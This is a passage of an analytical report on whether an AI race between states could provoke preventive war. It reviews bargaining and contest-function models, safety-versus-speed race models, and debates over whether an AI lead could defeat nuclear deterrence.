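So far we have assumed that both sides know p1, p2 and V2, but with AI they would be guessing. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that satellites can show a data center's size but not which algorithms it runs. Rendall and colleagues add that assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. Both sides might then expect to win. A government that is unsure of its rival's strength also has to choose between offering a lot and gambling on a smaller offer, and in Powell's account the best choice usually carries some risk of war. Mistakes of this kind could cause a war even where the condition allows a peaceful bargain.

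But doubt can also prevent an attack. Suppose A thinks there is a one in four chance that B's lead will cut A's odds to 0.1, and otherwise expects them to stay at 0.5. A's expected p2 is then 0.4, which turns the first case into the second. *Demonstrating Restraint* lists several things a rival might doubt, including whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether the United States is on course to get one. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction before they have experience of it. They consider an attack most likely if it became evident that a rival's leading AI systems were improving themselves at a runaway pace. By then, however, B's AI might already be good enough to defeat the attack, in which case p1 would have fallen as well.

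The condition also treats the shift in power as something that happens to B, like population growth, but B chooses to build the AI. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) find that if A can see perfectly whether B is investing in new military power, A's threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace prevails. But if B can hide the investment, it may be tempted to present its new strength as an accomplished fact. A knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence. AI seems closer to the second case, because a large data center is easy to see but its purpose is hard to determine.

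A may also be unsure what B wants. *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, models a declining state that responds to a rising one with limited containment short of war. Containment leaves the rising state with less to gain from pretending to be friendly, so friendly behavior becomes better evidence of its aims. The declining state can then refrain from preventive war even during a large shift in power, and fights only if it knows that the rising state's goals are incompatible with its own. This reassurance weakens if B's goals can change. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that leaders are replaced, and that overwhelming power may change what they want.

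### Who pays for a war, and what it settles

The people who start a war suffer only part of the damage. In one of Powell's models, the faction in power also cares about staying there. Suppose the country would win a war with probability 0.6, victory would raise the faction's chance of keeping power from 50 to 90 percent, and whoever governs keeps nine-tenths of the country's resources. The faction will prefer war to any settlement the rival would accept, as long as the war destroys less than about 28 percent of what is at stake. This is true even if the balance of power between the two countries is not shifting. Leaders who believed they would lose office if their country lost the AI race might likewise attack when their country as a whole would do better to wait.

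The condition also leaves out the cost of staying armed. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower worried that if the United States had to maintain its lead over the Soviet Union indefinitely, "the cost would either drive us to war" or lead to a form of dictatorship. In a separate model of this problem, Powell shows that if two very patient states together spend 12 percent of their resources every year on deterring each other, and a war would permanently destroy 10 percent, at least one of them prefers war even though neither is gaining on the other. The model concerns military budgets, so an AI race could lead to a strike in this way only if it became that expensive and nobody expected it to end.

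Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that one war settles everything. An attack on data centers might delay B's program for a year, after which B would rebuild with better protection. If an attack in the first case settled only an eighth of the later stakes, A's loss from waiting would fall from 4 to 0.5. B could make up for that loss out of today's stakes, so A would have no reason to fight even if it lost nothing by fighting. But a limited attack also risks less than a full war. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might try cyberattacks or conventional weapons if it thought it could remove the American lead without provoking full retaliation, and that having a non-nuclear option could make a strike more likely.

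Nuclear weapons increase what an attacker stands to lose. Suppose A would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If an attack were sure to cause one, V2 in the first case would have to exceed about 2,500 before A would consider attacking. If A put the risk at 1 percent, its expected loss would be only 10. That would still deter A when V2 is 10, but not when V2 is 100, because A would then accept losses of up to 39.5. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that either might accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent the other from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

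The same weapons also affect what A has to fear from waiting. If A's nuclear forces will still deter B after B has superintelligence, A can safely let B finish. If AI will defeat those forces, B would lose very little by fighting later, so c_B in the condition, which stands for that loss, shrinks toward zero and only A's own losses from fighting hold A back. A would be most tempted to act while its deterrent still worked but A expected AI to defeat it soon.

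## What does decisiveness do in models of an AI contest?

A state's chance of winning a war or a research race depends partly on its effort relative to its rival's. Economists describe this link with a formula called a contest function, which usually includes a number for decisiveness, or how much a small lead counts. Models of AI races use such formulas to show when states will cut safety to get ahead. They show much less about when a state will attack, although modelers could add that choice.

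### From a lead to a chance of winning

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares two kinds of contest function. In the ratio form, if the two sides put in efforts F1 and F2, the first side's chance of winning is

p = F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m),

where m is decisiveness. Here is what a lead of 60 to 40 is worth at different values of m.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance for the side with 60 | Chance for the side with 40 |
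|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 77% | 23% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests "poor-rewarding" when m is below 1 and "rich-rewarding" when it is above 1. As m grows without limit, the larger side becomes certain to win.

Hirshleifer points out that p can also stand for a share of the prize. Two firms might split a market 77 to 23, while two states whose efforts match those of the firms might have 77 and 23 percent chances of dominating the world. The formula and the value of m are the same in both contests, but only the second is winner-take-all.

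In the ratio form, a lead of 600 to 400 is worth exactly as much as a lead of 60 to 40. The other kind of contest function depends on the difference between the efforts:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (F1 − F2))),

where k plays the part of m. If k is 0.04, a lead of 60 to 40 gives a 69 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 600 to 400 gives more than 99.9 percent. So if two AI programs both grew tenfold, the race would become almost a foregone conclusion in one form and would not change at all in the other. Hirshleifer thinks the ratio form suits a uniform battlefield where both sides are well informed. The difference form suits conflicts in which the loser can hide, information is poor and the victor gets tired or distracted.

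The choice of form also affects whether both sides can stay out of the contest. In the ratio form they never do, because if neither side is making any effort, the smallest effort raises a side's chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent. In the difference form, a small effort raises it only slightly. In Hirshleifer's example, where k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 100 units of effort, neither side gains by starting. Both sides will stay out in this form as long as k times the prize is no more than 4, so doubling the prize has the same effect on this condition as doubling k, the decisiveness.

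One side may also give up. Suppose k is still 0.04, but the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side puts in about 66 units and has a 93 percent chance of winning, while the second puts in nothing and has a 7 percent chance. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, which later solved this model completely, finds that it always ends in peace, submission, insurgency or war, and that better weapons often drive conflict and less often resolve it.

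"Peace" in these models means that nobody spends anything on the contest. This is closer to race stability than to crisis stability, because neither side in the models can strike before the other is ready.

### When one power swallows the others

Rival powers can also stay independent for a long time while they keep fighting. *Anarchy and its breakdown* (Hirshleifer, Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2009), a version of an article that Hirshleifer published in 1995, compares international struggles over resources, gang wars in Prohibition-era Chicago and fights between male elephant seals to find what they have in common. Each contender divides its resources between producing things and fighting over them. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) summarizes the result that this kind of rivalry breaks down abruptly if decisiveness (m) is above 1 or if the contenders' incomes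 fall below what they need to survive.

A simplified version shows why the threshold is 1. Suppose two states spend the same share of their resources on fighting, and each round determines how they divide the resources for the next. One state starts with 60 percent.

| Decisiveness (m) | Larger state's share after one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 53% | 51% |
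| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 71% | 80% |
| 3 | 77% | 97% | almost 100% |

Each round shrinks the lead if decisiveness is below 1, but if it is above 1, the lead grows until one state has nearly everything. In *The macrotechnology of conflict*, Hirshleifer (2000) therefore expects a single dominant power to emerge in the long run unless decisiveness is fairly low.

Hausken changed one assumption, replacing Hirshleifer's single actors with groups whose members would each rather leave the fighting to the others, and got the opposite result. With groups, rivalry remains stable even when decisiveness is well above 1, although it becomes easier to upset as decisiveness rises. A national AI effort may consist of several private firms with their own interests, which would make it more like one of Hausken's groups than a single actor.

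An AI race would resemble the lower rows of the table if the leader could use its systems to earn money or do research that widened its lead. A laggard that saw this happening would have a reason to act early. But the contenders in these models fight all the time, so the models cannot show whether a laggard would act early.

### Trading safety for speed

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies a contest function to a race for a powerful and dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI or a new biological weapon.

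1. Two states each have a research capability, x, drawn at random between zero and some maximum. It stands for things like national income and military spending, which a state cannot change much during a short race.
2. Each state chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down one for one, so its performance in the race is x − s.
3. A contest function of the difference form, with decisiveness m, turns the gap in performance into each state's chance of winning.
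4. The winner builds the technology. It works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for both states.
5. The winner gets 1 if the technology works, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If the rival wins and the technology works, the loser gets 1 − η. Emery-Xu and colleagues call η "enmity". It measures how much worse it is to lose than to win, which makes it the prize.

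Suppose state B is slightly behind state A. B has a capability of 0.8, while A has a capability of 1 and has chosen a safety level of 0.8. For B, losing would be almost as bad as a disaster, so η is 0.9. B can match A's safety level or cut its own to 0.5, which would put it slightly ahead.

| Decisiveness (m) | B matches A's safety: chance of winning | B's expected payoff | B cuts safety: chance of winning | B's expected payoff |
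|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.40 | 52% | 0.30 |
| 5 | 27% | 0.27 | 62% | 0.34 |
| 20 | 2% | 0.09 | 88% | 0.45 |

At the lowest value of m, cutting safety barely improves B's chance of winning and makes a disaster more likely if B wins, so B does better to match A. At the other two values, B does better to cut. When m is 20, B's cut raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 46 percent, even before A cuts its own safety in response.

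If the two states in the model have equal capabilities and both know it, each ends up choosing a safety level of 2 / (m × η), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. When η is 0.9, both choose full safety up to a decisiveness (m) of about 2.2. Their safety level falls to 0.44 when m is 5 and 0.22 when m is 10.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, but how much has been proved depends on what states know about each other's capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states do not know their rival's capability, risk always rises with decisiveness, unless there is no risk at all. For the case where both capabilities are public, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than one decided almost entirely by luck. In their simulations of this case, risk climbs steeply, then falls slightly once the decisiveness parameter m passes 20.

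### Does it help to know how far along the rival is?

The second result is that ending secrecy can either calm a race or intensify it. States that discover a wide gap between them have less reason to compete, because the leader has room to be careful and the laggard has little chance of catching up by being reckless. But if disclosure reveals that they are nearly level, each may drop safety precautions to get past the other.

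Whether secrecy or disclosure is more dangerous depends on decisiveness (m). In the main simulation, where η is 0.9 and capabilities run from 0 to 1.44, secrecy is more dangerous when m is below about 6, and disclosure is more dangerous above that. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, if A is publicly ahead by 0.09, A chooses a safety level of only 0.1 and B chooses 0.01. Both would choose more safety if they could not see how close the other was. When luck plays a larger part, even a state that knows it is level with its rival gains little from cutting safety, and the main danger comes from weak states that gamble because they don't know how strong their rivals are.

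States are safest, or at least no worse off, when they do not know even their own capability. A modern AI program is unlikely to be in this situation, and Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as a lower limit on what states could know.

This means that if the United States and China told each other how far along they were, the danger would fall in an uncertain race and rise in a close race that a few months' work would decide. Governments would need some idea of m, the decisiveness of the race, to tell whether such an agreement was wise, but the model assumes that both sides already know it.

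Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev said that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", but the Soviet Union did not back up the boast. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40, and had learned that the Soviets had 4. A credible account of Soviet weakness might have prevented the rush. After the Soviets launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States sped up its own satellite program and launched a satellite four months later, as the model predicts for a close public race. These cases are better evidence of how fast states moved than of how much safety they gave up, because building many missiles quickly is dangerous for other reasons but is not the same as skipping tests.

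The example given for decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments could see that a bomb was achievable. American spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4 percent of national income by 1944, and the first test went ahead although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The timing fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, so fear of a German victory had grown along with confidence in the physics. We therefore cannot separate the effect of a rise in m from that of a rise in η in this case.

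### What makes the race worse

The basic model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but in a real race both sides run risky tests along the way. When the loser's safety also counts, each state bears the whole burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with the other side, so both are less careful. If η is 0.9, both states' efforts matter equally and neither knows its own capability, safety falls to 55 percent of what it would otherwise be, unless states would otherwise have been careful enough to reach the cap of 1. High decisiveness makes this worse, and the two effects together can make a race as dangerous as possible even when the prize is small.

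A state that minds a disaster less will cut safety more. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may be such states, and find that a democracy racing against one will cut its own safety in response. The model would apply equally to a government that did not believe it could lose control of its AI.

In the model, states cannot stay out of the race, raise their budgets, spy on each other or make agreements, and decisiveness does not change over time. Relaxing some of these restrictions could change the results. The model generalizes an earlier one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which covers only the most decisive kind of race because the team with the best performance always wins.

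### A race that only the strongest enter

A state that expects to lose may not race at all. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, use an all-pay contest, in which every team has to pay for its effort and only one can win. If team 1 invests x1 and team 2 invests x2, team 1's chance of reaching a dominant AGI is

p1 = a1 × x1 / (b1 + x1 + x2).

Here a1 is team 1's highest possible chance of winning, given its technology, and b1 measures how hard the research is. A team might fail even without a rival, so there may be no winner. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets nothing. Each team wants the highest chance of winning it can get without expecting to lose money.

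Their answer depends on a "competition coefficient", which is a / c − b, where c is the team's cost per unit of effort. Only the team with the highest coefficient invests. Suppose that a is 0.4 and b is 0.5 for both teams, and that c is 0.20 for team 1 and 0.25 for team 2. The coefficients are then 1.5 and 1.1. Team 1 invests 1.5 and has a 30 percent chance of success. Team 2 would gain at most 0.20 per unit of effort, less than its cost of 0.25, so this modest difference in costs is enough to keep it from competing.

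When the model has many teams, only those tied for first place take part. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of serious contenders will never be very large, and note that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patents in machine learning. Patents were a poor guide to who would compete, since that list omits OpenAI.

The result also depends heavily on what the teams want. Team 1 keeps the other out by spending everything it expects to win, which a government might do for national security but a company usually would not. If team 1 maximizes profit, it spends less and team 2 joins. In the example, team 2 then invests 0.78 and team 1 only 0.32, even though team 2 is weaker. The profit motive also explains why Hirshleifer found that nobody ever drops out when the ratio form applies. A leader that wants profit cuts its effort as soon as its rival leaves, which gives the rival a reason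 to return.

In this model, a second prize makes teams invest more. If the teams in the example also had a chance of up to 50 percent of earning 0.5 for a useful but less powerful system, team 1 would invest 2.75 instead of 1.5, and its chance of reaching the dominant AGI would rise from 30 to about 34 percent. Naudé and Dimitri welcome the extra research, which they expect to improve the quality of the result, but they accept that it makes public control more urgent.

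That seems to conflict with the finding of Emery-Xu and colleagues that a better outcome for the loser makes a race safer. The models differ in how the loser gets its reward. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, a team has to invest to have any chance of the second prize, so the prize encourages teams to invest. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the loser gets 1 − η without doing anything more, so a team has less to fear from losing. A plan to share the benefits of AI with a rival would therefore calm a race only if the rival could get its share without racing.

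Naudé and Dimitri also propose a tax on the winner, set higher for a less friendly AGI. In the example, a tax of 25 percent would reduce team 1's investment from 1.5 to 1, and a tax of 75 percent would reduce it to zero. The tax works by shrinking the prize, but no government could collect it from a rival state that had just won the race.

### Decisiveness, the prize and the ease of attack

These models involve three quantities that people often run together when they call a contest "winner-take-all" or "unstable".

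| Quantity | What it measures | Where it appears | How to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | How much a lead in effort raises the chance of winning | m or k in a contest function | Little that governments can do directly, since it depends partly on how much luck the research involves |
| Prize | How much better off the winner is than the loser | η in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues; the payoff of 1 or 0 in Naudé and Dimitri's | Share the benefits, or tax the winner |
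| Ease of attack | How much an attacker's effort achieves against a defender's | A separate multiplier on the attacker's effort | Harden, hide or duplicate the targets |

In Naudé and Dimitri's model the winner takes everything, but effort has an exponent of only 1 in the formula for the chance of winning, so a small lead in spending raises that chance only slightly. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which countries developing a slightly better fighter jet are unlikely to cut safety much, however bitter their rivalry, because losing the race would do them little harm.

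The two are easy to confuse because they have the same effect on racing. When capabilities are equal and public, safety depends only on m × η. States choose a safety level of 0.67 whether m is 10 and η is 0.3 or m is 5 and η is 0.6, so nobody could tell these two races apart by how recklessly the states behaved. However, sharing benefits changes η but not m.

Decisiveness can be confused with ease of attack because the letter m, which measures decisiveness here, represents offensive advantage in models of war, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note. Garfinkel and Dafoe instead define the offense-defense balance by how effective each side's investments are. Hirshleifer's formula can capture this by multiplying the attacker's effort by a number that reflects its effectiveness. Suppose two states have equal forces. If the attacker's forces count double, its chance of winning is 67 percent when m is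 1 and 89 percent when m is 3. If they count for half, its chance is 33 percent when m is 1 and 11 percent when m is 3. Higher decisiveness helps whichever side the technology favors, so it makes attack easier in the first case and harder in the second.

The same arithmetic shows how decisiveness affects Fearon's condition for preemption. If striking first makes a state's forces count for 1.5 times as much and m is 1, each of two equal states has a 0.6 chance of winning if it strikes first and a 0.4 chance if it is struck first. These are the chances in the earlier example, in which war cost each side 15 and bargaining failed once the prize passed 150. If m is 3, the first-strike advantage, which is the gap between the two chances, rises from 0.2 to 0.54, and bargaining fails once the prize passes about 55. If striking first brings no benefit, the advantage is zero at every value of m.

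However, this m describes how decisive war is, while the m in the racing models describes how decisive research is. A finding that AI research is highly decisive would not show that AI warfare is, because a lead of a few months might determine which state builds a powerful AI first even if nuclear weapons kept either state from winning a war between them.

### What a model of striking would need

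Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that rivals may attack to prevent a shift in power, but they leave attacks out of their model and focus on the dangers of the technology itself. They also argue that it makes little sense to treat such a race as bargaining over shares of a pie, because the winner's gains may be so large and sudden. If they are right, one cannot simply add Fearon's account of war to their model. Including attacks would require at least an option to attack during the race, a probability that the attack succeeds, a cost of attacking, and a description of the race afterward.

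A small addition to Hirshleifer's ratio form shows what these would do. Suppose B has 60 units of research effort and A has 40, and A can try to sabotage B's program. Success would cut B's effort to 40 and make the race even, but retaliation would reduce A's payoff by 1 whether or not the attempt worked. The table gives the lowest chance of success at which sabotage is worth trying.

| Decisiveness of the race (m) | Prize of 10 | Prize of 100 |
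|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never worth it | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 3 | 37% | 4% |
| 10 | 21% | 2% |

A prize of 10 tempts A to launch an attack that might well fail only if the race is decisive, because in a less decisive race A has a fair chance of winning without attacking. A prize of 100 tempts A even when the race depends a good deal on luck. These numbers apply to preventive attack, not to preemption.

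B, by contrast, gains less from striking as m rises. If the prize is 10, B would gain up to 4 by completely destroying A's program when m is 1, because A would otherwise have a 40% chance of winning. When m is 10, B would gain less than 0.2, since it is already almost sure to win. In a decisive race the laggard has more reason to strike, while in an uncertain one a leader with a solid lead may have more to gain from removing its rival.

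The expected timing of a rival's success also matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2016 model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state gets unreliable reports about a weaker state's weapons program. The strong state's estimate of when the program will finish predicts preventive war better than the program's existence does. The same would apply to an AI project that a rival thought was a year from success, but the models of AI races don't include estimates of time to completion. Bressler and colleagues model a decision to attack after states have armed, although the states choose how many arms to have rather than how much safety to give up.

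According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the historical evidence on whether arms races lead to war is mixed. Early studies found that rapid arms buildups were associated with the outbreak of war. Later studies found that short bursts of arming did not raise the risk, and that most arms races were associated with a higher chance of conflict, but not those that involved nuclear weapons or took place between bitter rivals. All of these were races to build more of a known weapon, so they are only a loose guide to a race to invent a new one, which may behave differently.

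## Would the first state to reach superintelligence take everything?

In a model of an AI race, the modeler chooses the size of the prize. In reality, the winner would take nearly everything only if four things happened in sequence.

1. AI takes over most AI research, and progress speeds up.
2. The leader speeds up before its rivals do, so a small lead grows into a large one.
3. The leader turns its better AI into much stronger armed forces or a much richer economy.
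4. This strength defeats a rival's nuclear weapons by destroying them before launch, cutting them off from their commanders or stopping them in flight.

Someone who gives each step a 70 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened should give the whole sequence about 24 percent. Even that may be enough to cause a preventive attack. In the earlier two-period case, A saw a one in four chance of becoming nearly helpless and had reason to attack only if a war cost less than 0.5. If the later stakes were 100 instead of 10, A would attack even if a war cost as much as 9.

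### The case for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early case for all four steps in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected billions of automated scientists and engineers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, and he used the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the effect of such a lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, well dug in, with at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but it lost the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributed the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

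If a century of progress fits into ten years, each year of lead is worth ten years at the old pace, so a lead of two or three years would match the one in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly. He also expected robot factories to raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. He thought nuclear weapons would not protect the state that fell behind, because better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage warheads, and factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

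The essay also contains a strong reason to doubt that such a lead would last. Aschenbrenner thought that China could easily steal the main algorithms from American laboratories, or the weights of an automated researcher, and then start its own acceleration with less caution. He argued that the laboratories should lock down their secrets and the United States should race, but a Chinese leader who believed his argument would have a motive for preventive attack.

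*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) later presented the same view. It predicts that superpowers will race for AI that offers an overwhelming advantage over everyone else unless states find a way to work together to prevent dangerous capabilities. If such AI is feasible, one of the paper's three predicted outcomes is that a single superpower gains unchallengeable global dominance.

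### Does a small lead grow?

Suppose two laboratories are three months apart, and each needs 12 months to build the next generation of AI. If every generation takes 12 months, the laggard stays a quarter of a generation behind. Now suppose that each generation halves the time needed to build the next. The leader finishes its second generation after 18 months, its third after 21 and its fifth after a little more than 23. By then the laggard has finished only two, so the same three-month lead now amounts to three generations.

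Halving cannot go on forever, but people disagree about how soon it would stop. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, cites an argument that computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which would make pushing the frontier forward harder than catching up with it. The paper concedes that better algorithms might not run into the same limit soon. In that case, each system could design a more efficient successor, and the leader could get far ahead.

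They also doubt that a lead of a single step would be decisive. If the leader's AI were at level 30, they suggest, a rival might have to be as far back as level 15 to be overwhelmed, and it has several ways to avoid falling that far behind:

- It can steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, and think quick fixes are very unlikely to raise them to level 4 or 5 within a few months.
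- It can imitate the model through distillation, which means training its own system on the answers that the leader's system gives to paying customers.
- It can sabotage the leader's data centers or bomb them.

The rival's ability to attack the leader offers little reassurance, because if that is the only way to contest the lead, the rival would have to attack to do so. Theft and imitation are more reassuring because they let the laggard catch up without a strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not treat any of this as conclusive, since AI may also help the companies defend themselves.

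### From better AI to stronger forces

A laboratory's lead is mostly in software, and turning it into military power takes weapons, factories and trained people. In his 2025 chapter in Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon imagines that AGI has a good idea for drone swarms. People would still have to build the factories and make thousands of decisions about production, training and tactics. They have different interests and private knowledge, and a more capable AI does not remove their disagreements. Fearon suspects that the main military benefit will go to whichever state uses AGI to make its defense industry far more efficient, which he thinks depends more on good government than on better AI.

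Fearon also guesses that once several states have AGI, it will favor defenders in conventional war. Attackers have to cross open ground, and better surveillance and targeting make that more dangerous. If each side can hack the other's forces, neither will be sure that its own systems will work, which might make both a little more reluctant to start a conflict. Early users of a new technology sometimes gain an advantage. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine stop Russian advances, but Fearon doesn't think such gains compare with the effect of nuclear weapons.

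In other historical cases, superiority did not lead to control. The political scientist Sam Winter-Levy pointed out in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. The United States was also the only nuclear power for several years after 1945, but did not use that position to disarm the Soviet Union. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, similarly argues that winning the AI race guarantees no economic or military benefit unless the winner has a way to convert the lead into one.

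Slow adoption is a good objection to the idea that a state could build a billion drones within months of inventing superintelligence. It is a weaker objection to claims about hacking, which needs no factories. Aschenbrenner's scenario for a lead of only months relies partly on AI that could shut down a rival's forces by hacking their computers. Fearon does not know whether that is realistic, but he accepts that a state which could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling its enemy's would have a great advantage in conventional war, at least for a while.

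### Could AI defeat a nuclear arsenal?

A state that can still destroy its rival's cities has not lost everything. Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by Rodriguez alongside Winter-Levy, described three ways the leading state might take away that ability. It could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, disable the networks used to order a launch, or build missile defenses that would stop any retaliation.

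Submarines are the main obstacle to destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, water blocks radar, and nuclear-powered boats are so hard for each other to detect that they sometimes collide. Since one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, missing a single boat could be ruinous. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each of 12 submarines, and the attempts are independent, its chance of sinking them all is only 54 percent. At 99 percent each, the chance rises to 89 percent, but it falls to 32 percent if the attacker must also hit 100 mobile launchers with the same odds. The attacker would do better if a single AI method either worked against every weapon or failed against every one, but it would then be risking its cities on a method that nobody could test on the real target.

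AI is a more promising tool against mobile launchers. States such as China parade them in public, and a system trained on photos of the parades could search satellite images for launchers much faster than human analysts. Defenders have cheap countermeasures, including decoys, nets over roads and faster trucks.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy think a cyberattack may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation, since even a bunker 700 meters underground needs some connection to the weapons. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, suggests isolating command systems more thoroughly from outside networks and protecting the remaining radio links with encryption and printed tables of random codes. The printed codes are probably more secure, because AI may be good at breaking encryption. Fearon adds that a command network would only be disabled temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the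 weapons or overthrow the government.

He considers perfect missile defense even harder. A state that could no longer rely on missiles could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, the way traffickers smuggle drugs, or send them by sea. Russia has already worked on a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part out of worry about American missile defense. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, respectively.

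Fearon distrusts arguments that grant AI whatever power it needs to win. He suggests that even a superintelligence could not break the laws of physics, predict a plan that a general had chosen by tossing coins in private, or give reliable odds for a one-time operation with thousands of untested steps. He thinks only something like mind control would get around all of a determined nuclear state's options.

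The weakness of this reply is that decoys, new submarines and redesigned command networks take years, and Fearon himself expects the speed of countermeasures to depend on politics. Winter-Levy sees the critical question as whether AI improves faster than states can adapt their arsenals. Rivals would notice thousands of new ocean sensors or a vast new missile shield, but they might not notice software that got much more out of satellite data the United States already collected. Such a sudden improvement could leave an arsenal exposed for a period without its owner knowing, and an owner who suspected this would have reason to fire early in a crisis.

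Some countermeasures would also make a crisis more dangerous. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider "dead hand" systems, which would launch an arsenal automatically unless somebody regularly stopped them, and letting more officials order a launch. Both would make retaliation more certain but accidental war more likely. AI could therefore make first strikes more likely without giving any state the ability to disarm a rival. Fearon, too, thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about mutual fear in an intense crisis.

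### Getting a hundred times richer

A leader might also win by economic growth, without any single military breakthrough. *Decisive Economic Advantage* examines this with a model of a leader and a follower that compete in AI capabilities, in the use of AI across the economy, and in computing infrastructure. A lead can feed on itself in three ways:

- **Intelligence explosion:** better AI speeds up AI research.
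- **Development flywheel:** wider use produces data that improves the models, which leads to wider use.
- **Hardware moat:** income from AI buys more chips, which produce better models and more income.

The simulations covered 4,000 combinations of assumptions, and an advantage counted as decisive if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. Between 40 and 60 percent of runs met this threshold, depending on how long the initial lead lasted and how capital adjusted. Of those, 96 percent involved self-reinforcing progress at the frontier. Only 82 of the 4,000 runs reached dominance through accumulation alone, nearly all of them through the hardware moat. The median time to dominance was about 14.5 years through accumulation and about 10 years with an intelligence explosion, though a few of the explosion runs took only three.

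In the simulation, the follower could also resist once it noticed the gap. One response, "full stack denial", slows the leader's research and restricts its ability to expand. When the follower began this at a fivefold income gap, it prevented dominance in over 90 percent of the accumulation cases but in only 12 percent of the intelligence explosions. Weak measures taken early worked better than strong ones taken late. The simulation does not include attacks, but these results would give a follower reason to act before it was sure that it needed to.

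The figure of 40 to 60 percent is a share of the assumptions the author chose to try, not an estimate of how likely dominance is. A hundredfold gap is also a demanding standard for whole economies. If two economies started at the same size and one grew by 30 percent a year and the other by 3 percent, the gap would take about 20 years to open. The model leaves out allies and other countries, and it measures income instead of military power.

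That last limit matters most, because nuclear weapons weaken the link between wealth and conquest. The American economy is far more than 100 times the size of North Korea's, but as Fearon notes, this has not allowed the United States to invade safely, or even to make North Korea stop building nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy points out that Russia, with an economy about a fifteenth the size of America's, can still limit what Washington demands by threatening to raise the risk of nuclear war.

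### What the loser would lose

Fearon compares a war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more, and it will normally care more about its own survival than its rival does about conquering it. Goldstein and Salib argue that this protection is limited in wars over less vital interests, in which nuclear powers usually neither use nor threaten nuclear weapons. They expect that if China won the race, the United States could still defend its own territory but would struggle to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The winner would gain a great deal, more than it could from most technologies, but not everything.

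*Superpowers and AGI*, published in 2026 by the American think tank CNAS, also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. It describes five ways Washington or Beijing could gain or lose power: economic growth, influence through information, military capabilities, loss of control and political effects. A state could therefore reach AGI first and end up weaker in some respects, for example by losing control of its systems.

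Rivals may still fear that the United States would exploit an AI advantage to threaten their survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* calls "trampling." The paper argues that such an advantage is probably not feasible, because the United States would first have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept, but foreign governments may be less sure.

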